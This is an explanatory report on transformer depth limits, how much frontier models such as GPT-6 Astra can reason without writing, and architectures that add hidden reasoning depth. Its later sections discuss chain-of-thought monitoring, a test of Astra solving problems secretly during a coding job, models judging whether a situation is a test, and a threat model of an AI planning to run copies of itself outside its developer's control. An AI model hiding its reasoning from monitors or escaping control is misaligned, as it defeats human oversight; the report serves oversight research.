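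These bounds apply only to hard attention and to the hardest inputs. Ordinary attention can count the 1s, so in principle it doesn't need written steps for this task. Amiri and colleagues argue that their bounds are still informative because transformers rarely learn such solutions for long inputs. When they trained networks on rows of up to 500 bits, writing the running result after every bit, every second bit or every third bit worked, but writing it less often failed.

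*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead models a transformer with no limit on depth but a limit on how much information can cross any dividing line in the text during one pass. The number of written steps this model needs grows at least in proportion to the input length when it has to decide which of two symbols is more common in a list, find two numbers that cancel out a third, or tell whether a path connects two points. Following a chain of links takes only as many steps as there are links, even in a much longer list.

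They then gave the first three tasks to GPT-5.2 at sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the tasks grew. With reasoning, it was almost perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the task. That matches the bound but doesn't prove the model needed that many tokens. For two of the tasks, 200 words of written reasoning were enough even at the largest size, while the model's hidden reasoning used considerably more.

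### What training finds and what each step costs

Results about what a transformer can do with written steps show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Impossibility results apply to every trained model that meets their assumptions.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, narrow this gap for tasks like the ball and cups. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns, through standard training, to write the ball's correct place after every move. But the trained network handles lists of moves only a constant factor longer than those in training. It handles much longer lists on tasks like turning a dial, where exactly one move leads from any state to any other. With cups, many different rearrangements take the ball from the second place to the third, and this similarity draws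 the network's attention away from the right move. Training the network repeatedly on its own correct chains, doubling their length each time, overcomes this limit up to the maximum length in their setting.

Long chains also cause failures in less simplified models. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a systematic search, but the models failed once the text grew beyond a certain length. Larger models handled longer texts, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Models that periodically replaced their written steps with a short summary solved very hard puzzles reliably.

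A model may also fail to use a method it could carry out. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to count symbols one by one in its reply, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the count.

Even when a model writes every step correctly, it must finish each one before starting the next. At 100 tokens per second, writing the ball's place after each of 262,144 swaps would take about 44 minutes. By the formula in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper on depth, an 80-layer network could in theory track the same swaps in a single pass.

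## How much can the newest models work out before writing anything?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can answer about half of the questions that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and it does so without writing any intermediate steps. The range is wide because the test has too few questions hard enough for this model. For GPT-5.5, the best model in the same test that spring, the figure was about three minutes. Both results are consistent with the depth limit, but the public evidence doesn't establish why Astra is so much better.

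### Difficulty in human minutes

In a no-CoT test, the model must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Current models usually reason in text that users don't see before they reply, so testers have to suppress this hidden reasoning too. For Astra, they told the model to make the final answer the first token of its reply, chose a low reasoning setting, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens. Outsiders have to trust that count, but OpenAI controls the model directly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models when the company prevents it from reasoning.

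Raw scores on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, applies this measure to immediate answers. It summarises a larger study, *Think Fast*, published in June 2026.

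The human times assume a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. For some benchmarks the researchers had real solving times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest they used estimates by the model Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{a}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of a correct answer to a question that takes people $t$ minutes, and $a$ sets how quickly that chance falls as $t$ increases. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent horizon.

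A different measure does not use human times. Ward and colleagues ran o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing, eight times on each question and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens that led to a correct answer. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

### Three minutes, doubling about once a year

The study covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, programming, general knowledge and detecting hidden messages. GPT-5.5 ranked first on both measures.

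| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Forecast for 2028 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 (167–691) | About 7 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Reasoning tokens of o3-mini | About 1,500 | 437 (341–571) | About 3,700 | About 12,000 |

The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. It changed little when Ward and colleagues dropped individual models or kept only questions with measured human times, and the doubling time in separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days. The estimate of GPT-5.5's horizon, for example, has a 95 percent interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

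Some of the questions test factual recall, so part of the growth reflects what models know rather than what they can work out. But a model that has learned to reason before answering may do badly when it has to answer immediately, which would make the horizons too low.

Progress has been faster when models may reason in writing. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with one of 182 days for software tasks with chain of thought, so horizons grow about fourfold in a year with written reasoning and twofold without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that horizons on cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different tasks and AISI's figure is for 80 percent reliability. But Ward and colleagues find that the trends with and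 without written reasoning diverged after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then, up to GPT-5.5, to the extra passes that written reasoning allows.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

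| Accuracy without written reasoning (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The testers used a new prompt for Astra that helped suppress reasoning, and they asked each question once instead of eight times. They doubt either change matters much, and such small changes are unlikely to explain gains of 50 or 60 points.

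Turning these scores into a horizon is harder. Astra scored 98 percent or more on ten of the benchmarks, and a test that a model almost never fails can't show where it would start to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they stand gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it is so flat ($a=0.276$) that a shift of five percentage points in accuracy would roughly double or halve that figure.

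The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question in them. This lowers the estimated horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to an hour. It is reasonable to guess that Astra can't do a day's work in one pass, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is a judgement call. Adding only one, with two-hour tasks, gives an estimate of 1.1 hours, while adding twenty gives 16 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it removes the tasks that Astra does best. The testers settled on "probably around 15-40 mins".

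On the adjusted curve, where $a=0.554$, Astra reaches 80 percent accuracy only on questions that take people about a minute and a half, so it isn't dependable on questions as long as its horizon. That horizon is also an average, and Astra's results varied widely by task. Its horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen and 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions.

AISI got a similar result from competition maths alone. According to OpenAI, the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, though it warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems. A newer AISI report, from December 2026, puts Astra at about 40 minutes and all the models tested before it at at most about 6, according to the Chinese news story *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). By these figures, Astra's horizon is roughly seven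 to nine times as long as those of the earlier models.

The *Think Fast* forecast of 7 minutes by 2028, based on data up to April 2026, was too low. Even the bottom of Astra's range, 8 minutes, is above it, more than a year early. At one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 15 should have taken 2.4 years, and going to 40 minutes 3.8 years. But one model doesn't establish a new growth rate, and the wide interval for GPT-5.5 overlaps with Astra's. The scores on individual benchmarks and AISI's comparison on a single subject are better evidence of a real jump than the combined horizons are.

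### Chains of facts

Chained questions leave less room for parallel work than most maths problems and puzzles do.

Greenblatt's questions about real people and places are the best earlier measurements. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes several precautions against models answering by association. Greenblatt combined facts that rarely occur together and made sure that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time. Greenblatt also left out phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

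| Best accuracy without written reasoning (%) | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 | near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 | near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 | near chance |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from runs with filler tokens. How well a model knows the facts also matters. On a subset of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent, though the worked examples in its prompt had also changed.

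These results exceeded what some researchers had expected. In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without chain of thought, and he proposed two test questions. The first asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The second asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The added step of turning the sum into an element's name was enough to make Opus 4.5 fail every time, while Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler tokens and 20 percent without them.

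Subramani wrote 24 questions and puzzles for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, all new so that neither model could have memorised them, and ran each at least 20 times. Four of them form a series of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of the city. The table counts each lookup or calculation as one step.

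| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The last capital down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The extra step itself seems to cause the drop at the end, since Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact. Going from the Danube to Ulm barely lowered accuracy, perhaps because the two names often appear together. The 20 percent on the longest question is four correct answers in 20, and a good guesser might do as well, because few surnames are very short or very long and so only a handful of elements are plausible.

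A question can be hard even when it takes very few hops. One asked for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Sol never answered it correctly, while Astra always did. Models receive words as tokens rather than letters, which may make the spelling step hard. Neither model could decode a message in an unfamiliar cipher. Subramani published exact scores only for seven prompts on which Sol did badly, so those scores overstate the usual gap, but Astra didn't do worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts.

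### How do these scores fit a fixed depth?

A task that takes a person thirty minutes can take a network fewer consecutive steps than that time suggests. People spend much of that time reading, trying ideas that fail and doing slow arithmetic, and a network can do much of this in parallel. Astra solves some problems that take people half an hour, but Subramani points out that the chained questions it gets wrong would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes. The time a problem takes people is therefore only loosely related to its serial depth.

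The chains are also short. Large open models have 60 to 80 layers, and even six lookups in a row would use only a small part of them. The open question is why earlier models managed far fewer lookups than their depth seems to allow, and why Astra does better.

#### More layers

Extra depth could explain a good deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from *Think Fast* that the no-CoT horizon of open models doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If that held for OpenAI's models, twice as many layers would multiply the horizon by

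$$2^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3}\approx 6.2$$

and turn 3 minutes into about 19. The post warns, however, that several other factors distort the estimate. Deeper models tend to be larger in other ways too, so layers alone probably do less than this.

OpenAI has compared Astra's depth only with GPT-4's. The depth of GPT-5.5 and Sol isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much deeper Astra is than either model.

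#### A different architecture

The repeated layers that the press reported for Astra are another candidate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused the publication behind the story of causing undue alarm. They also said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique, according to Fortune (2026).

Subramani considers repeated layers a likely explanation even if total depth has hardly grown. On a second run through the same layers, a model can use a result computed in the later layers to look up facts stored in the earlier ones, without first reducing that result to a single token. The small looped network of Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation well, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Astra. Raschka notes that making a model larger would also let it do more of its computation without writing.

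#### Better use of the same layers

A model can also improve with the same depth and design if each lookup becomes more reliable. If the steps in a four-step chain fail independently and each succeeds 60 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 13 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 81 percent of the time. Unreliable lookups can therefore make a model appear limited to two or three hops.

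Before Astra's release, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the model before later training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The study also finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

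draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. This makes progress in one pass look like a normal result of building better models. It doesn't identify what happens inside them, because more data, greater size and a new design can all lower perplexity. Subramani objects to "more intelligent" as an explanation for the same reason. Some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve and combine more facts before it answers.

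In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. This doesn't rule out an architectural cause for the no-CoT gains, although OpenAI found that the two changes go together.

#### Parallel work and memorised answers

Filler tokens, which add only width, give some indirect evidence of parallel work. Counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by 12.4 points, so Astra can evidently still benefit from spreading work on such problems over more positions. Filler had much less effect on most of the other benchmarks tested, and on one about strategic deception, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points. Greenblatt's earlier tests also suggest that parallel work is easier for models than sequential work. Models were better at adding up several unrelated facts than at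 following a chain of as many hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

Memorised answers probably explain some of the gains on well-known tests, as AISI's warning about its maths problems suggests. Subramani at first suspected that they explained most of the jump, but dropped that view after Astra did well on the newly written questions. A model that has memorised more facts about airports and rivers will also do better on chained questions, even if it is no better at chaining.

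These explanations can all be true at once. Memorised answers are the least convincing main cause. Finding the main cause among the others would require measurements inside Astra, or a comparison of models that differ only in depth or in whether they repeat layers.

### Why developers and evaluators track this

Companies monitor their models partly by having other models read the chains of thought. If a model works something out in one pass, there is no written reasoning to read, so a monitor can check only the model's actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this oversight is increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents behave as intended. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are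 weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

A longer horizon means that a model could do more reasoning unseen, but it isn't evidence that the model hides anything. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for a complex long-term plan. Astra's longer horizon leaves more room for unseen reasoning. OpenAI tested it on harder problems by asking it to solve maths problems secretly while doing a programming job. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

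## Which model designs remove the limit, and at what cost?

Four kinds of design each remove part of the limit, and all have drawbacks. A model can read the prompt without the causal mask, run its layers more than once before it answers, or feed whole hidden states from the top layer back to the bottom. Diffusion models don't generate text left to right. The designs that add the most depth also let a model do the most reasoning in a form that people can't read.

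### Reading the prompt in both directions

The smallest change is to remove the mask from the prompt only. In a prefix language model, all prompt tokens can attend to each other, and the model still writes its answer from left to right. An encoder-decoder, like the 2017 transformer, processes the prompt with an unmasked encoder, and the decoder attends to the encoder's top layer as it writes.

Developers can build an encoder-decoder model from an existing decoder-only model. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) copied the weights of Gemma 2 2B into both an encoder and a decoder, removed the encoder's causal mask, and continued training. They also trained a version that kept the mask.

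| Average benchmark score | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 2 2B | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, encoder masked | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| Encoder-decoder, encoder unmasked | 49.7 | 46.4 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. Removing the mask raised the score by 4.1 points before tuning and 4.7 after. The last two rows differ only in the mask, so this is better evidence about its effect than most comparisons between designs. But the masked version also beat the original after tuning, so something other than removing the mask helped too. The encoder-decoder has twice as many parameters as the original and is deeper, since information from the prompt can pass through 26 encoder layers and then 26 decoder layers before the first answer token. It takes about as much compute to run as the original, because each token goes through only one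 of the two halves.

T5Gemma 2, a later model built the same way from Gemma 3, consistently outperforms Gemma 3 on long texts. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) attributes this to both the encoder's unmasked attention and the decoder's access to the encoder's final-layer states.

The mask matters much less when a model only has to classify a text and does so from the last token, which can attend to the whole text. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) turned Gemma 2 2B into a classifier called Gemma Encoder, which averaged 89.4 points without the mask and 88.6 with it. When the masked version used the average of all positions, most of which can't attend to the whole text, it scored 84.5. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports gains of up to 2.4 points for models that make a decision in a single pass, at four of the five sizes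 tested.

Unmasked reading can also reduce accuracy. *Project Ariadne* (2026) trained a 24-layer model to plan chemical syntheses. Removing the mask from the prompt lowered the model's top-ten accuracy from 42.5 to 29.4 percent on the simplest type of prompt and also lowered it on the other types.

The main drawback appears in long conversations, because exact reuse of the KV cache depends on the mask, as *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) points out. *Context Language Models* (2026) estimates the effect of losing the cache for a 27-billion-parameter model with a 20,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply. The turn takes $1.41\times10^{14}$ operations if the prompt has only grown at the end, and 7.7 times as many if the model can reuse nothing.

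Training also becomes less efficient. Zhang and colleagues split each text in half and scored predictions only in the second half, whereas a masked decoder learns from every token.

A model that reads its prompt without the causal mask still has a fixed number of layers, so the same depth limit applies to its first answer token. For long enough prompts, the model cannot solve problems outside TC0 by that token.

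### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, the design that the press attributed to GPT-6 Astra, adds depth without adding parameters. It usually has opening layers, a middle block that it runs several times, and closing layers. In the Pelé example, a result from layer 45 could then reach layers 20 to 35 on the next run, without the model writing "Brazil" first.

A fixed number of loops raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the depth is still fixed. Two runs through 60 layers, for example, amount to 120 layers. The number of loops can instead grow with the prompt length $n$. The class TC$^d$ is like TC0, except that the depth of its circuits may grow as $(\log n)^d$. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in their paper on padding that transformers with about $(\log n)^d$ loops and polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$.

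For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 10, so some multiple of 10 loops is enough for the problems in TC$^1$. These include tracking the five cups, evaluating a long logical formula and finding a path along one-way links. Problems in TC$^2$ take some multiple of 100 loops.

The proof that loops can't do more is short. A circuit of fixed depth can imitate one loop, so $(\log n)^d$ such circuits on top of each other can imitate the whole run. The other direction uses translation between problems:

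1. With enough blank tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything in TC0, which lets it carry out simple translations from one problem into another.
2. With about $\log n$ loops, it can also find paths along one-way links. This lets it perform any translation that needs only logarithmic memory.
3. Every problem in TC$^d$ translates in this way into evaluating a circuit whose depth is about $(\log n)^d$.
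4. The transformer translates its input into such a circuit and evaluates it level by level as it loops.

If the exponent $d$ can be any whole number, these classes together make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists believe that some problems in P lie outside NC. If they are right, a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve problems that this many loops can't.

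Like the standard design, a looped network can be trained on all positions of a text at once, because information still moves only upward within each run. However, running a block four times takes four times as much computation as running it once, for every token of the prompt and the answer.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Continuous chain of thought (Coconut), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, gives the model the extra passes of written reasoning without generating words. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token. After a number of these steps, it starts to write its answer. Each step adds a full pass of depth before the first answer token, and the information passed to the next step doesn't have to fit into the 17 bits of a token.

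Hidden reasoning steps are harder to train than written ones. When the training data contains a written chain of thought, every input is known in advance, so the network can process all the positions together. The input to a hidden step doesn't exist until the model has finished the previous step, so training directly on hidden steps has to go through them one at a time.

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) work out which problems favour hidden reasoning, in which they include both Coconut and looped transformers. When a calculation consists of many small operations, some of which depend on others, a model that writes its reasoning can produce one result per token, so the number of steps grows with the number of operations. A wide enough hidden state can hold many results at once, so the number of hidden steps grows only with the longest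 chain of dependent operations. For 1,000 swaps of the cups, hidden reasoning needs about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,000 written steps.

In this setting, $(\log n)^k$ hidden steps again correspond to TC$^k$, while the same number of written steps stays within TC$^{k-1}$. The written steps can be divided into $(\log n)^{k-1}$ groups of $\log n$ steps. A fixed-depth circuit can imitate each group, because $\log n$ written steps add nothing beyond TC$^0$, and chaining these circuits gives a total depth proportional to $(\log n)^{k-1}$. Hidden reasoning is therefore stronger for the same small number of steps if TC$^k$ and TC$^{k-1}$ differ. But it requires a much larger network, since the construction's size grows with the total number of operations.

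Xu and Sato also tested small looped transformers against models that wrote out their steps.

| Accuracy (%) | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Decide whether a path connects two of 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100 |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Count the edits that turn one string into another | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

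Loops reached high accuracy in fewer rounds, as the theory predicts, though 64 written steps did best on two of the four tasks. A loop takes far more arithmetic than a written step because it recomputes every position, while a written step computes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is comparable, since loops make better use of parallel hardware. They used looped transformers for these tests because Coconut was harder to train.

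Written reasoning has an advantage over hidden reasoning when a task calls for random trials. For example, the number of ways to make certain logical formulas true is very hard to calculate exactly but easy to estimate by trying random assignments and counting how often they work. A model that samples its written tokens can run such trials, while hidden reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no chance until the model writes its output. They prove that written reasoning can solve estimation and sampling problems that hidden reasoning can't, assuming that randomness helps with problems of this kind. Because this advantage comes mainly from sampling rather than from the use of words, a design that combines hidden states with sampled tokens may also have it.

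### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues propose a combination of this kind. Their full-bandwidth transformer picks and writes tokens as usual, but each new pass also receives the top-layer state from the pass before. A standard decoder starts a pass with the embedding $e_t$ of the newest token. The full-bandwidth transformer starts with

$$u_t=W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous top-layer state and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state thus supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through.

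Wang and colleagues point out that writing $T$ tokens with $L$ layers takes a chain of about $T\times L$ layers with or without feedback, so feedback doesn't increase the total depth of generation. It changes how much information can travel along the chain. Each hidden state in their test model has 1,536 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 24,576 bits. In a small experiment, they gave the model texts that ended in a colon and tested whether a classifier could recover a fact stated earlier. At the bottom of the network, the classifier did no better than chance with ordinary inputs and was right in at least 99.6 percent of cases with feedback. Wang and colleagues caution that the model may not use this information.

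Feedback also usually starts only once the model begins to write, so the first token of an immediate answer gets no extra depth. The model can instead read the prompt twice. In the second reading, each position also receives the top-layer state that its left-hand neighbour had after the first. This doubles both the depth available to the first answer token and the computation needed to process the prompt. On multiple-choice tests, most of the improvement came from the first extra reading. With two extra readings, a model trained on 100 billion tokens matched a standard one trained on 400 billion.

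#### Training in parallel

Feedback makes each position depend on the finished state of the one before, so training would have to go token by token. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) uses this sequential training. Wang and colleagues avoid it with an approximation. They run the network over the whole text as usual, shift all the top-layer states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens there, and run the network again on all positions at once. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

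With three passes, a state can affect inputs at most two positions further on, but during generation the feedback continues over hundreds of tokens, so small errors could build up. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using ordinary batches for the first 75 percent of training and two-pass batches for the rest. The model's predictions became unstable when they repeated the feedback more times than in training. Using three passes in 3 percent of all batches solved this. The loss stayed flat over 30 repetitions, and the states were still stable after 1,000.

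However, the same proportions failed when Wang and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens. They restored stability by using either four passes in the final stage or three throughout the last quarter of training. They can't explain why so few passes are enough.

#### What a billion-parameter model gains

The table compares models after instruction tuning. The full-bandwidth models read the prompt once and used feedback only while generating output. The two maths tests count only the first attempt, and the two programming tests allow three attempts.

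| Accuracy (%) | Standard, 200B tokens | Full-bandwidth, 200B | Standard, 400B | Full-bandwidth, 400B | Standard, 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 62.9 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.6 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the benefit as roughly equal to training a standard model on 1.5 times as many tokens. But the extra passes also add computation. The smaller full-bandwidth model in the table took 1.28 times the usual pretraining computation for its number of tokens, and the larger one took 1.5 times. By that summary, a developer with plenty of fresh text could do about as well by training a standard model for longer. The individual results are somewhat better than the summary, since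 the smaller model roughly matches a standard one trained on twice as many tokens. The method is most attractive when good training text is scarce.

With feedback during writing switched off, the smaller model still scored 64.5 on GSM8K, a maths test, and 42.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. The unusual training therefore accounts for about a third of its gain in maths and two thirds of its gain in programming. Feedback made little difference on tests of writing and of following instructions.

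Feedback makes generation only 2.3 percent slower, but it has less obvious drawbacks. The model can't easily predict several tokens at once, a common way to speed up generation. To resume an old conversation, it needs hidden states that the saved text doesn't contain, though three parallel passes rebuild the cache to within about 1.2 percent. Reinforcement learning on text from another model needs a similar approximation, which Wang and colleagues have not tried in training. They also haven't tested any model larger than 1 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gains persist at the size of current commercial systems.

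### Filling in the answer in any order

A masked diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks. In each round, it runs a transformer without a causal mask over the prompt and the partial answer, then fills in some of the blanks. Because it recomputes the hidden states at every position in every round, its representation of the prompt can change as it fills in the answer. This also explains why prompt order hardly mattered for the diffusion model that Ok and Lee tested.

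A model that fills in its answer over several rounds, in any order, doesn't have to choose the first token first. To add 4,567 and 5,433, it could fill in the last digit first and work leftwards through the carries. Each round adds another pass through the model, so a token it fills in during round ten can draw on ten passes.

This design also loses the cache. *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a direct trade-off in which access to text on the right invalidates stored keys and values, and restoring the cache removes that access. *WeDLM* (2025) adds that the model must recompute even the tokens it predicts early, because their states depend on blanks it hasn't filled yet.

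As a compromise, many recent models generate text in blocks. Within a block, all positions can attend to each other, but no block can attend to a later one. With one-token blocks, the model would be an ordinary decoder. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists models with up to 30 billion parameters that use blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. Even with blocks of 32, a token can attend at most 31 positions ahead, so much of the left-to-right restriction remains.

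### How much reasoning can stay out of sight?

The designs differ widely in opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between points that people can read. The table combines growth rates derived by Brown-Cohen and colleagues with Redwood Research's rules for other designs. $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $d$ the hidden size. The examples start from a 60-layer model with 5,160 steps per pass.

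| Design | Opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decoder | Proportional to $L(\log T+\log d)$ | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer | One pass times the number of loops | 10,320 for two loops |
| Layers that update a state token by token | Proportional to $(L+T)\log d$ | Over a million for 131,072 tokens |
| Continuous chain of thought | One pass times the number of hidden steps | 5.16 million for 1,000 steps |
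| Full-bandwidth transformer | One pass times the number of tokens written | 5.16 million for 1,000 tokens |
| Diffusion, only text passes between rounds | One pass | 5,160 |
| Diffusion, hidden vectors pass too | One pass times the number of rounds | 165,120 for 32 rounds |
| Hidden memory kept between conversations | No fixed bound | |

The full-bandwidth transformer shows how total depth differs from opaque depth. Its chain of computation is no longer than that of a standard decoder writing the same text. But a standard decoder can return information to its bottom layer only through the tokens it writes, while the full-bandwidth transformer can carry a line of reasoning through a thousand passes without any of it appearing in the text.

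Some designs that carry a running state don't belong in the third row. Redwood Research notes that Mamba and DeltaNet layers normally update their state one token at a time, but that a much shallower parallel calculation gives the same result, so their depth is only moderately higher than a standard transformer's.

The figures also depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the half-finished text of a diffusion model as readable if people can interpret its tokens. Redwood Research accepts this but suspects such text is harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because the model changes the text in many places at once. DiffusionGemma passes hidden vectors as well as text between rounds, so Redwood Research counts it as deep. DiffusionGemma's developers at Google DeepMind report they can often work out what these vectors encode.

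#### The case for and against

The argument for these designs is that a standard model may waste computation by recomputing results its top layer had already produced. Wang and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor longer training would give the lower layers access to those results. Hidden reasoning may also need fewer steps on problems that split into parallel parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs to keep models easier to oversee. In Redwood Research's fuller version of this argument, some of the most worrying things an AI could do, such as planning how to run copies of itself outside its developer's control, seem to require long chains of reasoning in which each step builds on the last. A standard model has to write down much of such a chain, where a monitor can find it, but a model capable of deep hidden reasoning doesn't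 have to. It may still tend to write its reasoning down, but Redwood Research expects that training could remove this tendency much more easily when the model doesn't depend on it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose monitors that read hidden states directly. Redwood Research doubts that such tools can replace written reasoning soon and expects them to work less well on models that have learned to think in less human ways.

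However, low opaque depth does not guarantee honest or legible reasoning. A standard model's chain of thought can be garbled or omit what drove its answer without changing the model's opaque depth. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants a figure that developers can calculate before they train a model, and it recommends that they track and publish that figure.

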